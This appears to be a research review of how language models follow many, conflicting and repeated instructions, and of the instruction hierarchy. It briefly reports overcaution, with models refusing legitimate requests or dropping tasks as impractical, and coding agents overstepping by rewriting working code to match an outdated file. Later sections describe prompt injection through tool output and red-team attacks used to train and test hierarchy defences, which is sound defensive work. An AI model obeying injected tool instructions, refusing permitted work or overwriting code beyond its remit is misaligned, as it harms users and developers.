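| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Four of the 800 responses to prompts with 80 instructions were perfect, and none were with 120 or more. The abstract says that every model reaches zero by 80.

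The fall is steeper than a constant failure rate per instruction would produce. Sonnet 5 followed all ten instructions in 93.8% of its responses, which implies that it followed each one about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 60% of its responses to 80 instructions would have been perfect, and 36% of those to 160. The instructions also got easier on average as the lists grew, because the five fixed ones are harder than most of the others. But the writing itself gets harder when dozens of prescribed words have to fit into an essay of limited length, so the fall doesn't measure only the model's ability to keep track of instructions.

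Markdown had no consistent advantage over plain text. For most models, the follow rates for the two formats differed by only a point or two, in either direction. The open model Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain text at 160 instructions. The other formats also made little difference, except with Gemini. When 40 instructions were written as prose, Gemini's follow rate was 18 points lower than with plain text, and many of the affected responses contained a fragment of the model's own checking instead of an essay.

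Placement mattered more than format in four of the five models, but no single placement was best. With 160 instructions, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message had these effects on the follow rate:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 6.6 points.
- Qwen 35B gained 5.1 points.
- Qwen 27B lost 1.8 points.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 8.7 points.
- Sonnet 5 showed no significant change.

The smaller differences may be noise. Eliav's confidence intervals appear to treat every check as independent, but at this size the 12,800 checks per placement come from only 80 responses. A developer who switches models would do better to test both placements than to rely on a general rule.

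### From 500 keywords to 5,000

The best-known earlier result comes from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, each listed as a separate instruction. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included about 69% of the words when given 500. The researchers found three patterns of decline as the number of instructions grew, and the table gives one model's follow rates for each.

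| Pattern | Model | 10 words | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, then steep | o3 | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Steady | GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Steep, then flat | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |

As lists grew, models increasingly left words out instead of using a similar word, such as "accountable" for "accountability". They were also more likely to include words near the top of the list, and this bias was strongest at around 150 to 200 instructions. With fewer, the models could handle the whole list, and with more than 300, they dropped words throughout it. Putting the most important instruction first therefore helps mainly in the middle range.

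Newer models have exceeded these limits. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test and reported the results in May 2026 in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models performed much as before, but the new ones included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list into the thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000, though its score dipped at 4,000.

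New kinds of failure appeared at these sizes. Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Opus refused some lists because random words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" set off a safety filter. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical.

GPT-5.5 handles 5,000 required words in Arize's test but fails more than half the time with seven instructions in the 15-model study. Much of the difference comes from how the tests are scored. A response that leaves out about 50 of 5,000 words still follows 99% of its instructions, so a model could average 99% without producing a single perfect response. The tasks also differ, since a required word can go almost anywhere and rarely affects the next one, while "exactly three paragraphs" and "each sentence longer than the last" both apply to the entire text. Arize presents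 its result as evidence that long instruction files now work, but concedes that it tested only whether models include named items.

### Expressing the limit as a number

A claim that a model can handle 200 instructions means little unless it specifies what kind of instructions. Kutomanov proposes a standard unit, an instruction to replace one word with another. The model receives a meaningless string of common nouns and a list of replacements, such as "james → hang" and "reign → steal", and has to return the string with only those words changed.

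Software generates each task at random, so a model can't have memorized the answers. The software also computes the correct output and compares it with the response word by word. Every place where a replacement should occur counts as one trial. Each instruction affects only its own words, so obeying one never makes another harder to obey, as can happen when a model writes an essay or a business report.

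Kutomanov then fits a statistical model of how the success rate changes with the number of replacements, the length of the text, the position of the word and the share of words to change. The instruction capacity is the number of replacements at which the fitted success rate falls to a chosen level. Based on 642,430 trials, GPT-4o mini had a capacity of 37 to 38 replacements at a 95% success rate. The capacity dropped to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

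GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the number is weak evidence about current models. The method could still be useful for comparing them, because it gives a limit with a margin of error instead of a score at an arbitrary size. Kutomanov hopes eventually to express the load of any prompt in the same units. That will be difficult if capacity depends heavily on the kind of instruction, as it seems to. In the keyword test, GPT-4o mini was already down to 94% with ten words and 66% with 50.

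### How far this applies to real prompts

Developers rarely write prompts like these. Someone who needs JSON doesn't also ask for Markdown headings, and few people need a report containing 5,000 prescribed words. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* estimates that real systems typically combine two to six main instructions, about format, length, tone and safety, for example, plus unstated norms. Most of the models it tested began to fail within that range, though some of the test instructions were unusual, such as writing a sentence that correctly states its own word count.

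Long system prompts contain many instructions, but most apply only in certain situations. Claude's guidance on eating disorders, for example, doesn't apply to a question about tax. If a prompt has 100 instructions and each applies to 5% of replies, about five apply to a typical reply. If the model follows each of those 98% of the time, about 90% of replies would follow all five. If all 100 applied every time, only 13% of replies would follow them all.

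This calculation assumes that instructions that don't apply to a response don't affect how well the model follows the ones that do. The stacking experiments can't test this assumption, because every instruction in them applies to every response. One experiment with coding agents gives it some support, since the size of the configuration file made no detectable difference to adherence.

When instructions are conditional, the model also has to work out which ones apply. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from real agent applications, many of them conditional. According to Kutomanov's review, the prompts averaged 11.9 requirements each, and even the best model met every requirement in fewer than 30% of the prompts. Performance generally fell as prompts got longer or contained more requirements.

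Those results are closer to actual use, but they are harder to interpret. Longer prompts usually belong to more complicated applications, so the number of instructions may not have caused the failures. A judge model also had to grade many of the requirements, and judge models make errors. A cleaner experiment would take one working prompt, add instructions that don't apply to the test questions, and measure whether the model still follows the ones that do.

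## Contradictory and repeated instructions

Developers train models to give a system prompt more weight than a user's message, which settles many conflicts between the two. That training doesn't help when two conflicting instructions have the same rank, as when both are in the system prompt or both are in one user message. The model then has to choose between them in some other way.

### How contradictions get into a prompt

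Contradictions usually appear when someone adds a line to a long prompt without checking it against all the others. A prompt with n instructions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, so 20 instructions make 190 pairs and 100 make 4,950. A 101st instruction adds another 100 pairs, and the person who adds it may have read only the part of the prompt they work on. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 describes many prompts as living documents that different people keep updating, and says several early users found contradictions in their main prompts when they checked.

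In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the 1,490-line prompt that Claude Code used in February 2026. Mason divided it into 56 blocks, labeled each by topic and type, and found 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions about TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a to-do list. The general instructions told the model to use it "VERY frequently" and "ALWAYS", but the steps for saving code changes and submitting them for review said never to use it. Mason infers that these parts were written by different teams or at different times, though the text alone can't confirm that.

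Mason rates these four contradictions as critical, but a sensible reader would probably treat the ban as an exception, since it covers two specific procedures. Mason analyzed only the text, without running the model. Testing what a contradiction does in practice requires deleting one side and comparing the results, which isn't always possible. *Imperative Interference* (2026), which experiments on running models with the same 56 blocks, counts only 22 that developers could remove without breaking tools or security policy.

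Sometimes software assembles the prompt, so nobody has written the whole text. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, builds its prompt from separate modules, depending on which features are on. One part requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call. Another calls for fewer than three lines of output and bans "mechanical tool-use narration". Mason thinks a model can't follow both in a task with several tool calls. That may be too strong, because a short reason before each call would fit if the limit applies to each message separately. Language models found this conflict, and Mason acknowledges in an October 2026 correction that no human verdict was recorded on their individual findings.

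Mason also found that the prompts of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex all direct the agent both to persist until it has finished the task and to ask before acting on an ambiguous one. OpenAI's own guide has a similar clash in its appendix, in a prompt for a retail agent. The agent must keep going until it has completely resolved the customer's query before ending its turn, but it must also get the customer's explicit "yes" before changing an order, which it can do only by ending its turn. The first requirement is nearly identical to text that the guide recommends for agents in general, so pasting even good advice into an existing prompt can create a contradiction.

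### The medical-scheduling example

The guide's main example is a prompt for "CareFlow Assistant", which books appointments for a healthcare startup. OpenAI presents it as a prompt that looks consistent at first glance. The assistant sorts patients by their symptoms into four priorities, from Red (an appointment within 2 hours) through Orange (24 hours) and Yellow (3 days) to Green (7 days). OpenAI points out two conflicts and repairs both:

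| Subject | First line | Conflicting line | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Never book without explicit consent recorded in the patient's chart | For Red and Orange cases, book the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient | Book the slot after informing the patient |
| Lookup | Always look up the patient's profile before doing anything else | When symptoms are highly urgent, direct the patient to call 911 immediately, before any scheduling | In an emergency, skip the lookup and give the 911 advice at once |

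Suppose a patient's symptoms count as Orange and the chart contains no record of consent. Booking a slot breaks the first line, while waiting for consent breaks the conflicting one and may let another patient take the slot. Another instruction in the prompt is to hold a slot tentatively and ask for confirmation when consent is unknown. This helps only if a tentative hold doesn't count as booking, which the prompt doesn't specify, and it doesn't cover a patient who has already refused.

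The lookup conflict is less clear-cut. Looking up a profile isn't obviously a scheduling step, so the assistant could look up the patient, give the 911 advice and then schedule. The instructions conflict only over the word "immediately", because a lookup delays the advice. A model could spend a long time reasoning about this, so the repair states the exception explicitly.

The consent repair is incomplete because informing patients isn't the same as getting their consent. An assistant that announces a booking and then makes it still breaks the first line. A full repair would have to specify what the assistant does when the chart contains no consent. It could book urgent cases anyway and let patients cancel, or it could hold the slot for half an hour while it asks. Someone at the clinic has to choose between these policies, because better wording can't settle a disagreement that the people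 who wrote the two lines never noticed they had.

The prompt has another gap that OpenAI doesn't mention: the most urgent cases are labeled "EMERGENCY", which isn't one of the four priorities. A patient with Red symptoms might get an appointment within two hours or advice to call 911, depending on whether the model treats Red as an emergency.

### How models choose between equal instructions

Experiments suggest that a model's choice between contradictory instructions is far from random. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two styles for naming the fields in a data file. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of the two, depending on the model and on whether reasoning was on. The researchers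 tested both orders, so the content of the instructions doesn't explain the result. OpenAI, however, says that GPT-5 tries to reconcile contradictions while other models pick "one instruction at random".

The first line also won 64% to 89% of the time when both lines were in the system message. In that test, the first line was labeled as an operator's policy and the second as a project's configuration, so the labels may explain part of the difference. When the two lines were in separate messages, the first line won 20 to 61 percentage points less often, and the later message often won.

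Within a single message, these models favored the earlier of two conflicting instructions. If a developer adds a correction at the bottom of a prompt without deleting the original line, the model may still follow the original in most replies. Laddha and colleagues tested short synthetic instructions on open models, so the preference could be weaker in larger commercial models.

In the scheduling prompt, the consent line comes before the booking line, which favors waiting for consent. The line is also a prohibition, which favors waiting too, because the 15-model study of instruction load found that models dropped a requirement when a prohibition conflicted with it. But nobody has tested either effect on this prompt, and a clinic shouldn't rely on the order of two lines to set its policy on urgent patients.

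Models rarely mention the conflict. In the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, a keyword search found wording that flagged or hedged the conflict in at most 2.9% of the replies that chose a side. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the contradictions models detect with those they report. The researchers wrote 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, then added contradictory requirements, such as exactly five sentences and at least ten. Human annotators checked the contradictions.

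In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers first asked models directly whether a request contained a contradiction. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of contradictions a model finds with the share of its reported contradictions that are real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%, while random guessing scores about 49%. The researchers then gave the models the requests without asking about contradictions. When a request contained one or two contradictions, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving the conflict itself and saying so in 9%.

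Mason argues that the agent that resolves a contradiction can't also detect it, because the judgment that smooths over the conflict also hides it. *ConInstruct* suggests that this is too strong, since a model that responds without mentioning a contradiction can usually find it when asked. Detection is harder when the two requirements are of different kinds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on contradictions within one kind, such as two different lengths, but 74.6% on those between kinds, such as a required phrase that clashes with the required style. The benchmark leaves out the vague conflicts that are common in real prompts, such as "be brief" alongside a length of 150 to 200 words, because annotators rewrote them.

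A sentence stating which side of a contradiction takes priority can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents worked on projects whose AGENTS.md file contradicted the existing code. When the file included a sentence making the code the authority, 91.4% of the agents' choices matched the code, 87 percentage points more than without it. The agents also reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs with the sentence. Without it, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. The paper tested conflicts between an instruction and a fact about the project, so the effect could be smaller when two instructions conflict.

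### Whether contradictions cost reasoning models more

OpenAI claims that contradictory or vague prompts can hurt GPT-5 more than other models, because it follows instructions closely and uses up reasoning tokens trying to reconcile them. This is plausible, because a model without a reasoning stage immediately gives an answer that follows one of the conflicting instructions, while a reasoning model may first write hundreds of tokens about whether a tentative hold counts as a booking. Those tokens cost money, delay the answer, and on a long task use up space in the context window.

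Anthropic makes a similar claim about Claude, based on transcripts of its own employees using Claude Code. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the skills and the user's instructions clashed. This conflict is partly between instructions of different rank. Anthropic found that Claude generally worked out what the user wanted, but had to think more carefully first.

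The system prompt was one source of the clash. In an older version, Anthropic told Claude to write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. Earlier models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted an instruction that was wrong for some requests, such as when a user preferred full documentation or very complex code needed a longer explanation. In the new version, Anthropic tells Claude to write "code that reads like the surrounding code", including in how many comments it has. This removes the contradiction by replacing the fixed limit with a standard that Claude can check against the project.

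Neither company gives token counts to support its claim. A developer could test this directly by running the same requests with the contradictory prompt and with versions that each omit one of the conflicting instructions, then comparing the number of reasoning tokens.

OpenAI did publish a before-and-after comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement Using the New Optimizer* (2025), but it doesn't measure this. The task was to write a Python script that finds the most frequent words in a large text. Nearly every line of the original prompt gives an instruction and then half withdraws it:

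- prefer Python's standard library, but use outside packages if that is simpler
- read the text only once, but reread it if that is clearer
- aim for exact results, but approximate if the difference doesn't matter in practice
- avoid global variables, but provide a convenient one
- keep comments minimal, but add explanations where helpful

OpenAI had GPT-5 write 30 scripts with this prompt and 30 with a version that its optimizer tool had rewritten.

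| Measure | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average running time of the scripts | 7.9 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Peak memory | 3,626 KB | 578 KB |
| Scripts with exactly correct results | 100% | 100% |
| Adherence, graded from 1 to 5 | 4.40 | 4.90 |
| Code quality, graded from 1 to 5 | 4.73 | 4.90 |

The running time is for the finished scripts, not GPT-5's reasoning. OpenAI expected the mixed signals to cause subtle errors, but every script was correct, perhaps because the user's message spelled out the sorting rule in both conditions. The rewritten prompt contained an almost complete solution, including the function that saves memory, which is enough to explain the largest improvement in the table. GPT-5 itself did the grading. The comparison shows the benefit of a detailed prompt over a vague one, and the contradictions may have contributed little.

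Two other studies come closer to the question. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) had models explain how seemingly contradictory statements could fit together. Failed explanations used more tokens on average than successful ones, even after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each pair. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family used about 60 times as many reasoning tokens as those in the GPT-5.6 family, so a contradiction that takes one model a lot of reasoning may take another very little. However, the study tested statements rather than instructions, and a judge model decided which explanations succeeded.

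In the tests by Laddha and colleagues, the order of the lines mattered less when models reasoned before answering. With reasoning, 10 of the 12 Qwen models followed the first line less often, and the rate for Qwen3-14B fell from 85% to 72%. The sampling settings also differed between the runs with and without reasoning, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The models still followed the first line most of the time, which suggests that reasoning often leads to the same choice the model would have made without it.

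Even when instructions conflict only mildly, models tend to follow fewer of them. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* reports a correlation of about −0.37 between how strongly ten instructions conflicted and how many the model followed.

### Why a second copy could help

Developers also repeat instructions, usually because a model has missed one. There is a technical reason why this might work. Most language models process text in one direction, so the internal state for each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it:

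state at position i = f(t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ)

When a prompt appears once, only its last token's state can depend on the whole text. If the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy comes after a complete first copy, so its state can depend on everything in the prompt.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) compares sending a question once with sending it twice in a row. The tests ran in February and March 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, with reasoning off. Across 70 combinations of model and test, repetition was significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none. At the significance threshold used, chance alone would produce about seven significant differences, some in each direction.

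Repeating the prompt helped most when word order had put the model at a disadvantage. In one test, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, so the model processes the names before it reaches the question. Adding a second copy of the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Multiple-choice questions improved more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it. Padding the prompt with periods to the length of two copies didn't help, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

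When models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in 5 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, since reasoning often begins by restating the question, which gives the model a second copy. Most strong models now reason before they answer, so they probably gain less from repetition.

The experiment also differs from how developers use system prompts. It measured whether answers were correct, not whether the model followed instructions. Finding the 25th name depends on combining information from two places. An instruction such as "do not use em dashes" can fail because of a trained habit, which reading the instruction twice may not change.

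It also repeated the entire prompt, so the second copy came after the question. When a line appears twice in a system prompt, the model processes both copies before it reaches the user's message, so the question can't affect how it reads either one. *OffTopicEval* placed its reminder after the user's question, which greatly improved some models' adherence but made others refuse legitimate requests.

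### Duplicated lines in practice

The best-known repeated instruction is the line banning goblins from Codex. TidBITS quotes an Ars Technica report that the ban is "repeated twice" in more than 3,500 words of instructions, which could mean two or three copies. Gizmodo prints the text around each copy, and there are two.

The ban appears once in the list of instructions for final answers and once in the list for the short updates that Codex sends while it works. A line about matching the model's tone to its personality also appears once in each list. Gizmodo takes the second copy of the ban as a sign of how important it was to OpenAI. It is at least as likely that the author wanted the ban to cover both kinds of message, in which case neither copy is redundant. OpenAI has not published a comparison of one copy with two.

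The white-bear study provides slight evidence that repetition helps suppress a word, because the rebound was generally weakest when the filler repeated earlier text. But it didn't test whether stating a ban twice improves a finished reply.

Anthropic used to repeat instructions deliberately because earlier Claude models sometimes needed to receive an instruction more than once, or gave more weight to text near the end of the context window. Claude Code's prompt therefore explained some tools in both the main text and the tool descriptions. For its newest models, Anthropic has deleted the duplicates from the main text. It found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but it had also cut other material from the prompt, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the repeats.

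Duplicates also make a prompt harder to maintain, because they can turn into contradictions. Thirteen of the 21 problems that Mason found in Claude Code's prompt were instructions that appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording. For example, the instruction to read a file before editing it was in the general section and in the descriptions of two tools. The three versions agreed, but if someone had later allowed an exception in one of them, the other two would have contradicted it. A developer who needs two copies can store the text once and have software insert it in both places.

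### Capitals and "NEVER"

Developers also use capital letters to stress instructions. In training text, capitals often mark warnings, and "NEVER" and "never" are usually different tokens, so a model can learn to respond to them differently. Developers used strong wording with older models because those models missed instructions more often. Anthropic has said it gave Claude Code particularly strong guidance to prevent disasters such as deleted files, even though the guidance wasn't right in every case.

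The main report of this backfiring comes from the makers of Cursor, a code editor that uses models from several companies. Their prompt contained the lines "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and "Make sure you have the FULL picture before replying". According to OpenAI's prompting guide, this worked well with older models, which needed the encouragement. GPT-5 was already thorough, and on small tasks it searched repeatedly when it could have answered from its own knowledge. After Cursor softened the wording, the team saw GPT-5 make better decisions about when to search. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* uses the same example to support its general advice to avoid "overly firm language".

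The same wording can help one model and harm another. Suppose firm wording multiplies the odds that a model will search by ten. An older model searches in 50% of the tasks that need it and 1% of those that don't. The wording raises these rates to 91% and 9%, which is a good trade. A newer model starts at 90% and 10%. With the same wording, it searches in only slightly more of the tasks that need it (99%), but in 53% of those that don't.

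There is little evidence that capitals themselves are to blame. Neither OpenAI document gives figures for the change, and Cursor altered more than the typography, since the new version also told the model to avoid asking the user for help if it could find the answer itself. The request for a full picture, which would mean the same in lowercase, may have caused the overreaction. In the word-count experiment by Zhan and colleagues, making an instruction more insistent with "Do not fail to" barely changed adherence, though that wording didn't use capitals. A proper test would change only the case of the letters and count both missed instructions and needless actions.

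Capitals also can't settle a contradiction when both sides use them, as the TodoWrite instructions did. As more lines use capitals, they do less to distinguish the important instructions from the rest.

OpenAI still uses them. The retail prompt in its guide includes "You MUST plan extensively", and the Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 use "NEVER" to forbid reverting changes that the agent didn't make. The second is easier to defend because an agent that applies it too strictly may ask an unnecessary question before undoing someone's work, while one that ignores it may destroy that work.

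## Conflicts between system, developer, user and tool

Models learn to rank a system prompt above a user's message through training on an instruction hierarchy, which sets the priority of each source of instructions. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) introduced the idea as a defense against attacks. Models at the time often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties, so a hostile message could override the developer's instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to ignore lower-ranking instructions that conflicted with higher-ranking ones. The model became far more resistant to attacks, even kinds not in its training data, and its scores on standard tests dropped only slightly.

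That version had three levels: system, user and tool. OpenAI later added one for developers, so the order in 2026 is:

1. system messages, from the company that provides the model
2. developer messages, from whoever builds a product on the model
3. user messages
4. tool messages, such as a web page, file or email that a tool returns

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a math tutor that the developer has told to help without giving away the answer. When a student asks for just the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0, the model should factor the equation and let the student take the last step.

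Codex gives configuration files such as AGENTS.md the role "user". Because an instruction's rank depends on its role, a company policy in AGENTS.md ranks no higher than a request typed by an intern.

### The hierarchy as a formula

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express OpenAI's rule in terms of sets of responses. B₀ is the set of all possible responses. C₁ is the set of responses that satisfy the system's instructions, C₂ the set that satisfy the developer's, and so on down to the tool's. At each level i,

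Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model starts with every possible response and, at each level, keeps only those that also meet that level's instructions. If none would remain, it ignores that level and moves on to the next.

Suppose the system message requires English, there is no developer message, and a user asks for a packing list for Norway, written in French. The user level allows only packing lists in French, so no response satisfies both levels, and the model ignores the user level. It can then give any response in English, even an ordinary paragraph instead of a packing list.

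Read literally, the formula treats everything at one level as a single block, so it drops the harmless request for a list along with the request for French. It even drops the subject, so an English essay about soup would be as acceptable as an English packing list. Guo and colleagues evidently don't intend this, because they describe the rule as ignoring only the conflicting instructions.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, avoid the problem by splitting each message into single instructions. A neural network checks every pair for contradictions. A solver, a program that searches for the best combination under fixed conditions, then chooses which instructions to keep. It can't keep both members of a contradictory pair, and among the remaining combinations it picks the one with the highest total weight. The weight of an instruction is

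w = b^(K − A)

where b is a large number, K is the number of levels, and A is 0 for system instructions, 1 for the user's and 2 for everything else. With b = 10 and K = 3, a system instruction weighs 1,000 and a user instruction 100. English plus a list comes to 1,100, while French plus a list comes to only 200, so the user gets a list in English.

The base b has to be large enough for the number of instructions. With b = 10, eleven user instructions would together outweigh one system instruction. Checking instructions in pairs also misses some conflicts. A response can satisfy any two of "Use at most 50 words", "describe ten cities" and "write at least ten words about each city", but not all three. Yang and colleagues leave out contradictions between instructions of the same rank, which they consider rare in practice, though Mason found several in Claude Code's prompt.

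The formula also gives tools more power than most developers would want. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page includes a line telling AI models to end with a particular emoji. A summary that ends with the emoji satisfies every level, so by the formula the model should add it. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) counts the same behavior as a failure. It treats a tool's output as information for the user's task, with no authority of its own to add instructions. A higher level can grant that authority, for example when a system prompt tells the assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. A document in a tool's output does not have that authority merely because it claims to.

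### Early tests with simple conflicts

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models, all now old, followed the system message over the user's when the two conflicted. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of conflicting instructions, such as English or French, all capitals or all lowercase, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. They put one instruction in the system message and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped the two, which gave 1,200 prompts in total. They checked the responses with verifiers.

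The table shows how often the models followed an instruction given alone, and how often they followed only the system's instruction when the user's conflicted with it. In the "emphasized" version, the system message included the sentence "You must always follow this constraint". The last column averages the results over all the versions, including longer and more realistic prompts.

| Model | Instruction alone | System against user | Emphasized | Average under conflict |
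|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |

The models could carry out these instructions, so the conflict caused most of the failures. Size didn't reliably help, since GPT-4o did slightly worse on average than its smaller version. Some results reflected biases unrelated to the instructions' rank. All six models tended toward lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and avoiding a keyword over using it.

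The models rarely mentioned the conflict, with rates from 0.1% of responses for Qwen-7B to 20.3% for Llama-70B. When GPT-4o did mention it, it followed the user's instruction in only 0.7% of cases, while Llama-70B did so in 37.7%. Geng and colleagues attribute this difference to OpenAI's hierarchy training. (GPT-4o often satisfied neither instruction in these cases, so it was better at not siding with the user than at siding with the system.)

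In a further test, the researchers put both instructions into one user message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing. One version set a chief executive against an intern, another a paper in *Nature* against a personal blog, and a third a majority of experts against a minority. They measured

priority adherence = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ is the share of responses that follow only the higher-ranking instruction and R₂ the share that follow only the lower-ranking one.

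| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every claim to authority, expertise or consensus produced a higher figure than the system role did. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn these social patterns from the enormous amount of human writing in pretraining, but learn the system and user roles only in later training.

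The effect is less general than it looks, because only the appeal to a majority clearly worked in all three models. The researchers varied both the order of the two instructions and which one had the higher standing, so a model that ignored standing should score about 50%. Qwen's 54% for the executive is close to that. Claude's 32% is well below it and, taken at face value, means that Claude sided with the intern about twice as often as with the executive. The low figures in the first column show a preference for the user's message, which came later and contained the task, so they aren't evidence that models ignored roles.

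Anyone can claim that experts agree with them. If a model gives such claims more weight than message roles, a user can override the developer's system prompt just by making one.

### Training on easy conflicts

Guo and colleagues built their dataset to train models to follow the hierarchy, using reinforcement learning. Each task has a fixed higher-ranking instruction, such as including the word "kiwi", replying only in JSON or keeping a PIN secret. It also has an empty slot for a lower-ranking message meant to make the model break that instruction.

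During training, a second model, the attacker, fills the slot. It tests a draft on the model being trained and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final version several times, and a short program scores each answer. The attacker's weights never change, but the conflicts still get harder because it has to find messages that work on a model that keeps improving.

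The tasks are deliberately easy. If a model miscounts the words in a long response, a grader can't tell whether it made a counting error or followed the user's conflicting instruction. A hard task would also let the attacking model win without creating a conflict, for example by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words.

Code grades the responses because judge models make mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit those mistakes. In one of two examples from Guo and colleagues, the system message told the model to label a text's sentiment "positive", "negative" or "neutral" and output nothing else. A developer message then asked for a capital first letter. The model answered "positive", as the system message required, but the judge model scored the result as a win for the attacker.

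A model could also learn to refuse whenever a password comes up, which protects the password but makes the model useless for many ordinary requests. Some training tasks therefore contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a made-up PIN to use in testing, and count a refusal as a failure. Leaving these tasks out of training raised average adherence to the hierarchy slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But it lowered the model's score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on sensitive questions from 77.3% to 61.3%.

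Training on the full dataset raised GPT-5-mini's average adherence from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Some of the tests closely resemble the training tasks, but adherence also improved on others that don't. The table shows some of the results. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model receives from a tool, such as a web page.

| Test | Before training | After training |
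|---|---|---|
| System against user, conversations of several turns | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user, conversations of several turns | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer, conversations of several turns | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 0.93 | 0.94 |
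| Share of chat comparisons won against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Performance on conflicts between system and developer messages didn't improve at all, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why. Grading may be part of the reason. Judge models grade many of the tests that differ from the training tasks, and both judge errors printed in the paper involve a system message and a developer message. If judges often misgrade this kind of conflict, a better model could get the same score. The model may also have learned to distrust users and tools without learning much about how system and developer messages rank against each other.

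The last two rows show a small loss in chat quality. OpenAI lists them under the heading "No capability regressions". That is true of the mathematics test but hard to apply to a fall from 0.71 to 0.66. Neither document gives a cause. A plausible one is that training on short, artificial tasks made the model's ordinary writing less appealing, even though the researchers mixed in some writing and tool-use tasks to prevent this.

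Safety improved more. On difficult conversations modeled on real ones, with a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The researchers didn't train the model on such conversations, because code can't reliably grade them. They think the model improved because an unsafe user request conflicts with the higher-priority policy.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a shared bounty, usually $510, for breaking a given model on a given type of task. People succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the latter (an average of 52, compared with 33). Having the trained model check its own responses in a separate step reduced their success rate to 7.1%. A model trained specifically to attack the finished version also kept getting better at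 it, so the training makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

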